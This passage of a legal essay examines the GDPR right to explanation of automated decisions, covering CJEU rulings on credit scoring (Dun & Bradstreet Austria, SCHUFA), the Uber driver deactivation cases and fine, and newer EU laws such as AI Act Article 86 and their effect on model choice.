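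Both sides also had to address trade secrets. Recital 63 protects them, but does not allow a controller to withhold all information. Wachter and colleagues expected trade secrets to limit disclosure heavily, as they had under the Directive. Selbst and Powles found it inconsistent to rely on Recital 63 while dismissing Recital 71 on the ground that recitals are not binding. As a partial solution, Edwards and Veale suggested post-hoc methods that only query a model and observe its outputs, which can produce an explanation without revealing the model's internal structure.

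Most later papers favoured some form of the right. *Why a Right to Legibility of Automated Decision-Making Exists in the General Data Protection Regulation* (Malgieri and Comandé, 2017) read the articles together and concluded that people must be able to understand both how an algorithm works and how an organisation uses it. *The Right to Explanation, Explained* (Kaminski, 2019) gave more weight to the recitals and the regulators' guidelines, because companies and regulators follow them in practice even though they are not strictly binding. *Rethinking Explainable Machines* (Casey, Farhangi and Vogl, 2019) emphasised the regulators' powers to investigate and fine, and expected companies to respond by auditing their algorithms, starting at the design stage.

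The dispute matters for the incentive argument because the two readings would affect developers very differently. If Wachter and colleagues are right, a controller can comply by describing its system in general terms, and the GDPR gives developers as little reason to choose simpler models as Colorado's duty to list inputs does. On Selbst and Powles's reading, the controller must provide information that people can use, which may be difficult with a complex model. They accept that this would bar organisations from using a technology that cannot provide the required information. The CFPB took much the same position on American credit law in 2022.

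Selbst and Powles opposed having the law prescribe one kind of explanation. They feared that a duty to list the principal factors behind a decision might prevent beneficial uses of neural networks that developers could explain in another way. American lenders have had roughly that duty since the 1970s, and some still adopted machine learning, so this fear may have been exaggerated.

### Whether the right would help

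Edwards and Veale, a lawyer and a machine-learning specialist, raised a separate objection, arguing that even if the right existed, it would be a poor remedy for much of the harm algorithms cause.

One reason is that people often want something other than an explanation. Mario Costeja González, whose case established the "right to be forgotten" in 2014, wanted Google to stop showing an old newspaper page about a debt he had repaid. He apparently did not care why it ranked so highly. Another reason is that many algorithms, such as the risk scores American courts use for defendants, only advise a human and so probably fall outside Article 22.

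Some harms are visible only across a group. In 2013 the researcher Latanya Sweeney searched for 2,184 names that Americans associate with a particular race. On one of the two websites she tested, names associated with Black people were 25 percent more likely to bring up an advertisement suggesting an arrest record. An explanation of why one person saw one advertisement would probably not have revealed this pattern. Showing someone an advertisement is also probably not a "decision" with serious enough effects for Article 22 to apply.

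Most people also lack the time, money and expertise to use explanations. Edwards and Veale compare them to online consent, which is supposed to give people control over their data but usually amounts to ticking a box under a policy they have not read. They warn of a "transparency fallacy", in which the law gives people information but leaves them to protect themselves.

They looked for alternatives elsewhere in the GDPR but found similar weaknesses in the rights to erase one's data and to move it to another company. Removing one person's data hardly changes a model trained on thousands of people, and the right to move data probably does not cover what a company has inferred from it.

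Edwards and Veale had more hope for duties that apply before a system is in use. Controllers must build data protection into the design of their systems and assess the impact of high-risk ones in advance. The duty to assess impact covers extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with serious effects, and its wording does not require the decisions to be solely automated. If serious risks remain, the controller must consult the regulator, which can ban the system. The GDPR also encourages voluntary certification. But they noted that regulators lack money and technical staff, that earlier privacy seals had a bad record, and that impact assessments could turn into form-filling.

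Their criticism is weakest for credit decisions, and they concede that an explanation may help someone overturn a refusal. The Finnish case fits both views. Information about the man's score showed that he had a claim, but he needed an official with the power to obtain that information.

Edwards and Veale's alternatives might not relieve the pressure on developers to use simpler models. A refused applicant asks for an explanation long after the developer has chosen a model, whereas an impact assessment or certification scheme can influence the choice itself. Edwards and Veale hoped that certification would encourage algorithms that people can scrutinise more easily, so anyone who worries that a right to explanation favours simpler models should also worry about certification.

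### The question left for the courts

Wachter and colleagues acknowledged that their conclusion might not last. They wrote that a right to explanation of specific decisions could still emerge through national legislation, voluntary action by controllers, or a broad reading of Article 22 or Article 15 by the courts. They thought the two judicial routes were the most plausible, though they still considered the one through Article 15 unlikely.

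By then, scholars had made most of the arguments that the text could support. In 2025, the Court of Justice decided two questions in a case about a phone contract that would have cost ten euros a month: whether a person who asks for "meaningful information about the logic involved" must be told how the system used their own data to reach its result, and how much of this a company may withhold as a trade secret.

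## A refused ten-euro phone contract: CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The contract would have cost ten euros a month. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused to conclude or extend it with a customer, whom the court papers call CK, because an automated assessment had put her credit standing too low. The assessment came from Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), a credit agency. CK wanted to know how D&B had arrived at it, and the dispute led to the judgment that now governs explanations under the GDPR, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). (The CJEU is the Court of Justice of the European Union. It interprets EU law for national courts, which then decide the cases themselves.)

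CK first complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. D&B went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her more. It had already told her that certain socio-demographic data about her had been "given equal weighting". In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that nobody could understand from this how the score had come about, and its decision became final.

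D&B gave CK no further information after losing, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, held that the company had done enough. The city refused enforcement in January 2020, according to the reference that Vienna's administrative court sent to the CJEU two years later (Verwaltungsgericht Wien, 2022). The court, which was hearing CK's appeal, suspected that the information D&B had given her was untrue. That information, including a score, showed very good credit standing, yet the profile used to refuse her the phone contract rated her as unable to afford ten euros a month.

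To enforce the 2019 decision, the Vienna court had to say exactly what D&B must do, so it appointed an expert. The expert's minimum list had four items:

- the personal data that D&B had turned into factors, such as CK's date of birth, sex and address
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value CK had received for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value

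To let CK check all this, D&B was also to supply a list of the scores the same calculation rule had produced in the six months before and after hers.

The list seems to describe a scorecard. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that the formula averages values from 1 (best) to 5, and that CK has a 2 for her age, a 2 for her sex and a 5 for her address. Her score is 3. With the expert's four items, she could recalculate the score, see that her address had worsened it the most, and check whether D&B had put the address in the right interval. She could not do this from the phrase "equal weighting" alone, even if it is accurate.

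### A score can be a decision

The phone operator, not D&B, had refused CK the contract. The GDPR guarantees information about the logic of a decision only when the decision is solely automated. The CJEU was already considering in a German case whether a credit agency itself takes such a decision by calculating a score, and it paused CK's case until it had ruled on that one.

The facts in the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) are similar. A woman failed to get a loan after the lender received negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked SCHUFA what it held on her. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its methods, but kept the individual elements and their weights secret and said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The German court that referred the case saw that this left her unable to get an explanation from either company, because SCHUFA owed her none if it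 took no decision, and the lender could not explain a score whose workings it did not know.

The only Article 22 condition seriously in doubt was whether a score counts as a decision, as Verfassungsblog (2023) explains. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the CJEU relied on the German court's finding that too low a score leads the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, companies could get around Article 22 by splitting the work between them. The CJEU therefore held in December 2023 that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it.

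This puts the duty to explain on the agency, which has the model. It also makes the duty depend on how the agency's customer uses the score, which the agency doesn't control. The same score could count as a decision if a phone operator's software applies it automatically, but not if a bank clerk treats it as one consideration among many.

A company that takes solely automated decisions also needs one of the exceptions in Article 22, and credit agencies may not have one. In September 2025, Austria's data protection authority found the credit agency KSV1870's fully automated rating of an energy customer unlawful and barred the agency from rating him this way without his consent, according to noyb (2025), the privacy organisation behind the complaint. But the energy supplier could lawfully automate its own decision. It received 6,000 to 10,000 applications a month, and the authority accepted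 that checking them by hand would take about 18 full-time employees, according to PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful*. Both companies still had to give an understandable explanation.

### From "meaningful information" to an explanation

The CJEU then considered what Article 15 entitled CK to know. It examined the article's wording, context and purpose, in that order.

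In the Dutch and Portuguese versions of the article, the word for "meaningful" stresses that the information must be useful, in the Romanian that it must be relevant, and in the Spanish and Polish that it must be important. The English and German words can mean both that people can understand the information and that it has some value. The CJEU treated these meanings as complementary, so the information has to satisfy all of them. It read "logic" just as broadly, partly because the Czech and Polish versions use words for "procedure" and "principles". On the wording alone, the article covers all relevant information about the procedure and principles by which a computer uses personal data to reach a specific result.

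The context added a requirement of form, because Article 12 obliges controllers to communicate in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible way, including about automated decisions. The Court also noted that Article 15 forms a whole with Articles 13 and 14. Wachter and colleagues had concluded from this link that Article 15 covers only general information about a system, but the Court did not.

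The Court based its decision on the purpose of Article 15, which it considered mainly to be helping people exercise their rights to express a view on a solely automated decision and to contest it. It reasoned that people who cannot understand the reasons for a decision before they contest it do not get the full protection those rights should give them. The Court then cited Recital 71 and concluded that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of the result it produced in their case.

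The argument from purpose is open to the old objection that the law could let people contest a decision without telling them the reasons. The Court thought such a right would be worth too little. It also paraphrases the recital somewhat loosely, dropping the ambiguous words "after such assessment". But national courts must follow the interpretation despite its weaknesses, and it settles the main point in the scholarly dispute by confirming that the right exists, binds controllers, and extends to individual results.

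### What the explanation must contain

The controller must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. The explanation must let the person understand which of their personal data went into the decision. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it must also let them understand how the controller used those data.

The Court held that a controller cannot comply merely by handing over a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or by describing every step of the process in detail, because neither is a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. The expert's list therefore looks insufficient, since the formula alone would not have satisfied the GDPR. It also looks excessive, since the Court repeated regulators' guidance that a controller need not necessarily disclose the full algorithm. But the Court did not go through the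 list item by item, so the Vienna court could still have found some of the items necessary.

The Court instead suggested a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what change in a person's data would have changed the outcome. For profiling like that in CK's case, the Vienna court could find it sufficient for D&B to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result. In the invented example, D&B might write, in one sentence and without a formula, that it had used her age, sex and address, and that with an address valued at 2 instead of 5 her score would have been 2 instead of 3. CK could not readily act on this, because she would have to move house, but she could contest it. The most useful fact in the Finnish credit case, that the man would have got his loan if he had been a woman, was also a counterfactual.

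D&B can calculate how CK's score would change if her data were different, but the phone operator sets the threshold. Unless D&B knows the threshold, it cannot tell her whether a score of 2 would have got her the contract. The judgment gives a credit profile as an example of a "result", so D&B could probably explain only the score. CK would then have to ask the operator about the threshold.

A GDPR explanation has to go further than an American adverse action notice, which can list a factor without showing how it affected the decision. Two weeks after the judgment, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), Austria's data protection authority, wrote to the financial services trade association that it would now apply a high standard. It said that a general description of the scoring procedure would probably not be enough and that the information had to relate to the individual's case. It also reminded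 the agencies that it could fine them.

The Vienna court also asked whether the explanation must let CK determine if the decision was really based on the information she received. The CJEU answered only part of this. CK can use her general right to see the data about her to check that they are correct. If D&B withheld the profile it actually sent to the operator, it must give her that profile. It must also explain why that profile differed from the favourable one she had received. But the Court did not say that she must be able to test the explanation herself. A false or merely approximate account breaches the duty to describe what the controller "actually applied", yet she may need a regulator or a court to discover the breach.

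### Trade secrets go to a judge or regulator

D&B had relied on a trade secret since 2019. Austria's data protection act supported its position, because people generally had no right to access their data if doing so would endanger a company's business secrets.

The CJEU held that national courts cannot apply such a rule, because EU law requires them to balance the interests in each case and a member state may not fix the result in advance. A controller that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must now give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the person's interest in knowing against the company's interest in secrecy and decides how much the person may see. It may allow full or partial disclosure, but should not refuse to provide any information at all. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, so it would cover the expert's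 list of other scores if that list identified anyone.

*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a comment by consumer lawyers on the judgment, calls this a first step but points out that consumers still cannot demand the protected information directly and have to trust an official to read it for them. The official needs enough technical knowledge to distinguish information that would reveal the model from information that would only explain it.

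Even so, under this procedure a company no longer benefits from simply asserting a trade secret. The Federal Administrative Court applied it in May 2025 in a separate case, reported in PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*. A credit agency had answered a request in 2018 with three pages and denied making automated decisions. It also claimed to have no specific scores, but the proceedings showed that it had sent companies a score of 2.02 for the complainant, meaning "very good creditworthiness". The agency invoked trade secrets but did not identify them or hand them over, despite the court's repeated requests. The court rejected this defence and gave the agency four weeks to explain.

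### Rulings since the judgment

The Vienna court does not seem to have published a final decision in CK's case. Other courts have mostly argued about who may ask for an explanation, and the highest courts in Austria and Germany have both defined that group rather narrowly.

In June 2026 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, ruled on the case of a man whose credit score a mail-order company had looked up in 2019. A low score could lead the company to refuse payment by instalments automatically, and the lower court thought this possibility was enough to require an explanation. The credit agency asked whether it had to explain itself just because it might "somehow, somewhere, at some time" have contributed to an automated decision. The court sided with the agency because there must be a specific decision that had legal effects on the man or significantly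 affected him, and the lower court had not established what the mail-order company decided. The complainant with the score of 2.02 might have had difficulty meeting this test too, since a company is unlikely to have refused anyone a contract over such a good score.

On the same day, the court held in another case that general statistical values used in a scoring formula are not personal data, even if the agency uses them to calculate someone's score, so people cannot demand them under the general right to see their data. The court left open whether the values belong in an explanation of the logic, according to PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR Austrian court rules*.

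Janal (2026), in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*, complained that most German civil courts had kept their old positions and found new arguments for them. One difficulty was proof, because a refused customer cannot see how a bank used the score. In April 2025, the regional court in Bayreuth had offered a solution in *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (LG Bayreuth, 2025), presuming that a company that pays for scores relied on them unless someone shows otherwise.

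On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice set aside rulings against SCHUFA in four cases and sent the cases back to Dresden. SCHUFA formally won all four, but the court held that if a score decided whether a company would deal with someone, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data, such as past defaults or the length of the credit history, and how it weighed these ratings against each other. SCHUFA cannot refuse merely by calling its method a business secret (Rijo, 2026, *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*). In 2014 the same court had let SCHUFA keep its weights secret.

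The judges criticised six appeal courts for demanding too much proof from consumers. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (Hubrig, 2026) compares the new approach to lightning and thunder. When SCHUFA sends a score and a refusal follows promptly, the court presumes that the score caused the refusal. Hubrig welcomes this but objects that people can find out how the scoring system works only after it has harmed them. The text of the GDPR partly supports her objection, because it requires information about the logic "at least" where a decision is solely automated, which leaves room for other cases.

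The judges also doubted whether the right covers the "base score" that SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves. No lender uses that score to make decisions. People could face CK's problem again, receiving one score while companies receive another, but anyone a company refuses can ask about the score it used.

Kellner and Legath (2025), in *Vorabentscheidungsersuchen zum automatischen Scoring (Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung)*, note a further request for a CJEU preliminary ruling on automated credit scoring under Article 22.

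### Whether the model has to be simple

The Court set a standard for the explanation and left controllers free to choose any model, interpretable or not. But it also held that complex operations do not relieve a controller of the duty to explain, so a company cannot defend itself by saying that it cannot explain its model. The CFPB told American lenders much the same in 2022.

How much this pushes developers towards simpler models depends on which explanations national courts accept. A counterfactual explanation puts little pressure on them, because D&B can find out what CK's score would have been at another address just by changing the address and running the model again. This works for hundreds of boosted trees as well as for a table of points. The answer is also correct for the model D&B actually used, so it avoids the main weakness of post-hoc explanations that approximate a model with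 a simpler one. However, the Court said only that the Vienna court "could" find such information sufficient. Another court might want to know more about the procedure than what happens when one input changes.

The German standard seems harder to meet with a complex model. SCHUFA could print the weights of a scorecard, but a tree ensemble has no single weight for each type of data, so the developer would have to estimate each factor's share for each person. Courts have not yet said how exact these estimates must be, so a cautious developer might well choose a scorecard.

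SCHUFA switched to a simpler, published score a little over a year after the CJEU's judgment in CK's case. The timing fits the incentive argument but doesn't prove it, because the company was also under public pressure over secrecy and could have published an explanation of the old score without replacing it.

CK's own case supports the argument less. If the expert's list describes D&B's method correctly, the score came from a formula, a few factors and a table of intervals, which is about as simple as credit models get. She could not understand the method because D&B would not show it to her, so a simpler model would not have helped.

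## Uber's deactivated drivers, and which decisions are covered

CK was entitled to an explanation because the decision legally counted as one made by software alone. When a person takes a meaningful part in a decision, Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply, and several courts have held that the right to an explanation does not apply either. The ride-hailing company Uber has argued for years with its drivers, and recently with a regulator, about whether people took part in its decisions.

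### Four deactivated accounts

Uber drivers get their work through its app, so they can't earn money from Uber once it deactivates their accounts. Uber sent four drivers messages saying it had permanently closed their accounts because of fraud. Only one message described what the driver had supposedly done. The four went to court in Amsterdam, arguing that software had dismissed them and that Uber had wrongly refused to explain how.

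Uber replied that the software took only the first step. *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, describes a program called ERAF that used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud. Employees on Uber's risk team then examined the case, and under internal protocols they had to consider facts besides the program's output. Two employees had to agree before Uber deactivated anyone, according to *March 2021*, a summary of the first ruling by WageIndicator, a foundation that collects information on wages and labour law. The lower court accepted that people had been involved.

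On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in three of the four cases. The reviewers worked in Kraków, and nothing showed that they had contacted the three drivers. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber also gave the court no examples or figures of the team speaking to suspended drivers before deciding whether to close their accounts. Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers, quotes the court's conclusion that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act". The three decisions therefore counted as solely automated and breached Article 22.

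The fourth driver lost because Uber had held a personal interview before the deactivation, which made it plausible to the court that a person had really considered the case. The court did not need to find that the interview was fair or the accusation true. Because a person had taken part, the driver had no right to learn how the software worked, even though the same program had presumably raised the suspicion in all four cases.

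### What the companies had to explain

The court decided two related cases on the same day. In one, drivers in the United Kingdom wanted to know how Uber matched them with passengers, set fares and calculated their average ratings. In the other, drivers for Ola, an Indian-owned competitor, asked about its "fraud probability score", the earnings profile it kept on them and how it allocated rides. The court granted most of what the drivers wanted, according to Metikoš's 2023 case note, *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time").

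The companies had to disclose which factors their software considered and how much each counted "at an aggregate level". They also had to tell drivers enough to understand the reasons for a decision. A company could meet the first requirement without meeting the second. Suppose detours make up half of a fraud score on average, and cancelled trips and complaints a quarter each. This tells a driver who has made no detours little about why his own score is high. Under the court's second requirement, the company would have to tell him more, and the CJEU's judgment in CK's case has since confirmed that an explanation must cover the individual result.

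Uber and Ola both invoked trade secrets. Uber argued that drivers could use the information to get around its fraud checks and that competitors could exploit it. The court ruled that withholding all the information was neither necessary nor proportionate, because the companies could disclose part of it. Uber's concern about evasion is stronger for fraud checks than it would be for credit scoring. A borrower who pays bills on time to improve a credit score becomes a better risk, whereas a driver who learns that the software flags detours of more than 20 percent can keep cheating by taking detours of 19 percent.

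The drivers did not immediately get an explanation after winning. In October 2023 the Amsterdam district court found that Uber had not complied with the order in the cases of two drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal. According to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement by the union that supported them, Uber had sent more information about the human review, which the appeal court had already dismissed as symbolic, and nothing about the automated part. Uber had to pay the drivers €584,000, plus €4,000 for every further day until it complied. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), an entry in an EU agency's database, gives the same figures.

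The appeal court's ruling on scope may matter more in the long run. The court held that Article 15 entitles people to an explanation only of solely automated decisions with serious effects. It conceded that the Dutch text could be read more broadly, but relied on the English and French versions. Metikoš finds those versions just as ambiguous, because they also contain the words "at least in those cases". Austria's data protection authority had read the article more broadly in 2020 and granted a request about a decision that was not solely automated. Metikoš prefers the Austrian reading because software can play a crucial part even when a person makes the final decision. The CJEU did not have to settle the question in CK's case, which concerned a solely automated decision.

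### The fine of August 2026

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000. The fine is the second-largest under the GDPR, after the €1.2 billion that Ireland's regulator imposed on Meta in 2023.

This case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained to the French regulator, the CNIL, on behalf of 171 drivers. The Dutch authority took over because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the same complaint had already led to two smaller fines, one of €10 million for failing to inform drivers and one of €290 million for transferring their data out of the EU.

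The new fine concerns events between 2018 and 2022. The AP found that in that period Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated drivers whose ratings stayed low. Suspected fraud included taking needless detours to raise the fare and accepting trips with no intention of completing them, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

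The AP found that Uber breached Article 22 by leaving these decisions entirely to software, and Article 13 by not telling drivers enough about it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the national regulators, summarises the findings in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Rijo (2026) reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* that the AP did not publish how much of the fine was for each breach, and puts the total at roughly 46 percent of the legal maximum.

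Uber disputes both the facts and the size of the fine. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it never closed such accounts permanently without human review, and that it had never automated permanent deactivation. The last claim contradicts the AP's finding on low ratings. Uber also called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, and said that 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That number covers a single year and leaves out everyone suspended on suspicion of fraud. Uber has appealed, and no court had given a final decision when the EDPB published its summary in October.

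Uber was fined for automating decisions without human review and for providing poor information, not for using complex models. An interpretable model would not have reduced the fine for the lack of human review. A minimum customer rating is about as simple as a model can get, and any driver could follow it, but Uber would still have breached Article 22 by letting software enforce it alone.

Article 13 concerns what a company tells people when it collects their data, so this fine was also not for refusing to explain an individual decision. Uber's penalty in 2023 for failing to explain its decisions to the two drivers was €584,000, less than a thousandth of this fine. Judging by these sums alone, a company would worry more about who makes its decisions than about how easily it can explain them.

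### Keeping the model and adding a person

A company in Uber's position can keep its model and have people check what it recommends. If Uber's figure of 126 deactivations a year for low ratings is right, and each review took two hours, one employee could have done them all in six or seven weeks. Reviewing fraud suspensions would take more staff time, though Uber has not said how many there were.

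Under the GDPR as the Amsterdam court reads it, meaningful human review removes both the restriction on automated decisions and the duty to explain them. A company with such review could lawfully use recommendations from a model that nobody understands. This is a problem for the incentive argument, in which a developer must either explain a complex model or replace it with a simpler one.

For a human review to count as real, the European regulators' guidelines require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data. The Amsterdam ruling shows that a company must also be able to prove that the review was real. Two employees and a written protocol were not enough, while one interview was. Uber might have done better if it had recorded what its reviewers looked at and how often they overruled the software. If they had cleared 30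 of 200 suspected drivers, a court could hardly have called the review symbolic. Clearing none would have made it look as if nobody had checked, even if the software had been right every time.

For credit scores, the CJEU's SCHUFA ruling, issued eight months after the Amsterdam judgments, makes it harder to avoid the rules on automated decisions by adding a human reviewer. A score may still count as an automated decision if the reviewer nearly always follows it.

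Whether a reviewer needs to understand the model depends on the decision. Someone checking a suspicious detour can look at a map of the trip, see whether a road was closed and ask the driver, all without knowing how the software flagged it. A credit score is a prediction, so a loan officer reviewing one has no such event to check. If the screen shows only a default risk of 12 percent, the officer can correct wrong data or add information the model lacked, but otherwise has little basis for disagreeing. To review the prediction itself, the officer needs some explanation of it. So a lender may still want an interpretable model, or at least a good post-hoc explanation, even where it doesn't owe the applicant an explanation.

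Human review can also make decisions more or less accurate. Suppose the software flags 100 drivers, of whom 80 have committed fraud and 20 have not. Deactivating all of them means 20 mistakes. If reviewers clear 15 of the innocent drivers and 10 of the guilty ones, the number of mistakes falls to 15. If they clear the same 15 innocent drivers but 30 of the guilty, it rises to 35, although some people would accept that to spare the innocent drivers. None of the rulings required evidence that Uber's reviewers improved its decisions.

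Software sets drivers' pay for each ride and chooses which driver gets it, and it makes these decisions too often for anyone to review them. WIE International, a foundation acting for drivers, is challenging this in a Dutch class action. In its summons, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, the foundation alleges that these are solely automated decisions, that none of the exceptions in Article 22 applies, and that drivers don't know how their data affect their income. Consultants hired by the foundation estimate that 48 percent of the drivers in a Dutch dataset earned less per hour as a result, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. No court has tested these claims.

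Uber could not sensibly have an employee approve every ride offer. If the court decides that Article 22 covers pay and ride allocation, and Uber then finds a lawful basis for automating them, it will owe drivers an explanation of its machine-learning models. Uber would face something like the choice that the incentive argument describes only if it owed that explanation.

### Laws that reach decisions with a person involved

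Three EU laws adopted since 2023 include a right to an explanation even when software only contributes to a decision.

The *Platform Work Directive* of 2024 protects drivers, couriers and others who find work through an app. Under Article 11, they can demand an explanation of any decision that an automated system takes or supports, and the platform must give them a contact person to discuss the reasons with. A platform that restricts, suspends or closes an account, or refuses to pay for work, must state its reasons in writing by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can then ask for a review, and the platform must answer within two weeks. Under Article 10, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account. Uber's fourth driver would have had a right to an explanation under these rules, despite the interview.

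Article 18 of the *Consumer Credit Directive* of 2023 gives borrowers similar rights whenever a lender's assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data. They can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can also give their own view and request a review. A lender that turns them down must tell them that it used automated processing and that they have these rights. If this law had applied in 2015, the Finnish applicant could have demanded an explanation even if an employee of Svea Ekonomi had approved the refusal. It would probably not have helped CK, whose contract was for a phone service rather than a loan.

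Article 86 of the EU's *AI Act* is the broadest of the three. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain "high-risk" AI systems, if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on someone who believes those effects have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring and the management of workers among the high-risk uses. The person can ask what role the system played in the decision and what the decision's main elements were. When the Amsterdam court ruled in 2023, the Commission's draft contained no such right, and Metikoš criticised the omission.

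The duty to explain in Article 86 falls on the organisation that uses the system, even if it bought the system. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a compliance guide, says that the developer's job is to supply the information that organisation needs to give an explanation. A bank that buys a complex model will therefore want one that comes with usable explanations. Under the SCHUFA ruling, by contrast, the duty can fall on the credit agency.

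| Law | Trigger | What people can get | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 86 | Decision based on the output of a high-risk AI system, with serious effects | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 on paper; perhaps 2 December 2027 in practice |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | Explanation of the assessment, a chance to give one's view, and a review | 20 November 2026 |
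| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | Decision that an automated system takes or supports | Explanation, a contact person and a review; written reasons for the most serious decisions | 2 December 2026, the deadline for national laws |

The two directives depend on national laws, so what a borrower or driver can demand will vary somewhat between countries, at least until courts rule on the details.

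Under all three laws, a company can no longer avoid explaining a decision by adding a reviewer. This makes the incentive argument stronger than it was under the GDPR alone, because a lender with a complex model must explain its refusals even if a loan officer signs them. American lenders have long had to explain refusals, and some adopted machine learning anyway, though the European duties may be harder to meet. But Article 86, as worded, requires fairly little. A bank could describe the role of a credit model and the main reasons for a refusal without disclosing how hundreds of decision trees combine.

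The AI Act may favour simple software for another reason. One of its recitals excludes systems that only follow rules written by people from the definition of AI. A program like ERAF might not be an AI system if its dozens of rules were all written by hand, and Article 86 would then not apply to it. A company that wanted to avoid the Act could choose hand-written rules over machine learning even if it could easily explain either. This would make little difference for drivers, because the Platform Work Directive covers both kinds of system.

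### Whether Article 86 applies yet

The *AI Act* was generally due to apply from 2 August 2026, including its rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring. In July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and national authorities that were not ready. Many summaries describe this as a delay of the high-risk rules, so readers may easily assume that Article 86 was delayed too.

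The text suggests that Article 86 was not postponed. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the general start date did not change. The law firm Cuatrecasas's *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the postponed obligations for these uses are those in Chapter III, sections 1 to 3, which now apply from 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus AI*, from the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, identifies the same sections. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, with the remedies, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026.

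In practice, Article 86 may not get anyone an explanation before December 2027. It covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, describes the delay as covering the provisions that define the legal framework for these systems. A bank could argue that no credit model is legally high-risk until December 2027. An applicant could reply that Annex III lists credit scoring and that legislators could have postponed Article 86 explicitly if they had wanted to.

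The bank could also argue that its model was in use too early to be covered. Under Article 111, the *AI Act* applies to high-risk systems in use before a cut-off date only if their design later changes significantly. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte, the omnibus moved that date to match the new deadline. A credit model that a bank introduced in 2025 and left unchanged might therefore stay outside Article 86 even after December 2027. This gives banks a reason to keep old models, whether or not they are simple.

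The duty to supply instructions that help users interpret a system's output is also postponed, so an organisation that tried to comply today might lack the information it needed. Borrowers and drivers have better prospects under the two directives.

### Britain, California and the GDPR's possible revision

The United Kingdom kept the solely automated test when it rewrote its version of the GDPR. Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 2026, define a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement. When companies judge whether human involvement is meaningful, they must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. They may now automate important decisions on most legal grounds, unless they use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. They must still give people information about the decision and let them comment, contest it and have a person intervene. A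 company can still avoid these duties by adding a reviewer who is meaningfully involved in the decision.

California's rules take effect for existing uses on 1 January 2027. They cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making in areas such as employment, housing and lending, though much of the data that banks hold is exempt. People can ask how the technology used their information to produce its output and what the outcome was. To count as human involvement under the rules, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Uber's team in Kraków might have had that authority on paper, but Uber could not show that the team did the required analysis. The requirement that reviewers know how to interpret the output favours models whose output they can understand, but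 it does not require anyone to understand the whole model.

The EU may also loosen Article 22 itself. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which is separate from the law that delayed parts of the *AI Act*. Article 22 currently gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. The proposal would replace that right with a list of conditions under which companies may make such decisions. The conditions would be the same as today's exceptions, but a company could rely on a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. This would remove one objection to automated credit checks and perhaps to automated suspensions.

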